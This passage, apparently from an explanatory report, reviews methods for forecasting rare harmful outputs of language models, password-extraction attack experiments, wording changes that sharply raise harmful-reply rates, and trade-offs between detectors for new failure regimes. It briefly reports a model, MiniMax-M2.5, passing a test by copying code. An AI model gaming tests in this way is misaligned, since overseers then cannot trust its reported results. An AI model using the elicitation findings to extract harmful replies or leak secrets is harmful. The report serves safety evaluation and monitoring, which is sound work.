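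The method has two large limits for a developer worried about new regimes. It can only measure the probability of a behaviour that someone has named in advance, so it predicts how often a known failure will occur but cannot reveal an unknown one. It also requires test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in deployment, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study distribution shift.

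Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute, so most of the experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword instead. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the rate of harmful replies in general with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version, sampled replies from it, and weighted each reply by how much less likely the original model was to give it. If the unsafe version gives a harmful reply half the time, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those replies, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

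Their measurements also show that a single attempt reveals little. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when the researchers took only its most likely reply, but to 74 percent when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. Harmless-looking changes in wording also affected the results. One raised Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

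Angell and colleagues then used 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the predictions were accurate. The set contained 25 versions each of 309 requests, and the researchers split it at random, so nearly every request in the second group would have had another version of the same request in the first. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but weak evidence about new kinds of request.

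Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) reported less favourable results in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They applied the forecast of Jones and colleagues to real user prompts marked as toxic, to predict the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

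One reported cause of these forecasting errors is that rare kinds of input are missing from the test. In an experiment where users tried to extract a password, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of prompts. A test set of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87 percent of the time, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, the line fitted to its scores described only the ordinary attacks. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula can't help.

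Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained the models to fail more predictably. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. But a version of the method without a safeguard in the training improved the forecast while raising the highest chance of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The training also needs large samples of the rare inputs, or at least of similar ones, so it still requires knowing what kinds exist.

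### What a test should record

A developer choosing between detectors mainly needs to know four things about each: how long it takes to raise an alarm, how many false alarms it raises, how many hours reviewers spend on its alarms, and how much harm occurs before someone recognises the problem. The invented example below uses the coding agents whose new failure occurs ten times a day across the fleet, and assumes that a reviewer needs two hours to check an alarm.

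| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the alarm | 30 days | 5 days |
| False alarms per week | 1 | 20 |
| Reviewer hours per year on false alarms | 104 | 2,080 |
| Failures before the alarm, per regime | 300 | 50 |

If two such regimes appear each year, Detector B prevents 500 more failures but requires 1,976 more hours of work, or about four hours for each additional failure prevented. The extra work is worthwhile only if the failures are serious.

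If the average delay excludes regimes that a detector never finds, it rewards detectors that find only the easy ones. It is fairer to report these misses separately and count their harm until the day people noticed, or until the end of the test. Methods that control the false discovery rate limit false reports, but they do not measure what a detector misses. An alarm during a supposedly normal period may also be correct. MiniMax-M2.5's copied code came from a test that people had believed to be sound, so counting every alarm there as false would have penalised the tool for a real discovery.

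False alarms can also delay the response to a real one. Suppose the developer can spare 20 reviewer hours a week, but Detector B's false alarms take 40 hours a week to review. After ten weeks there is a backlog of 200 hours. If a new regime then sets off an alarm after five days, reviewers working through the queue in order will reach it about ten weeks later. By then the fleet will have produced about 750 failures, compared with about 300 under Detector A. A test that measured only the delay before the alarm would have favoured Detector B.
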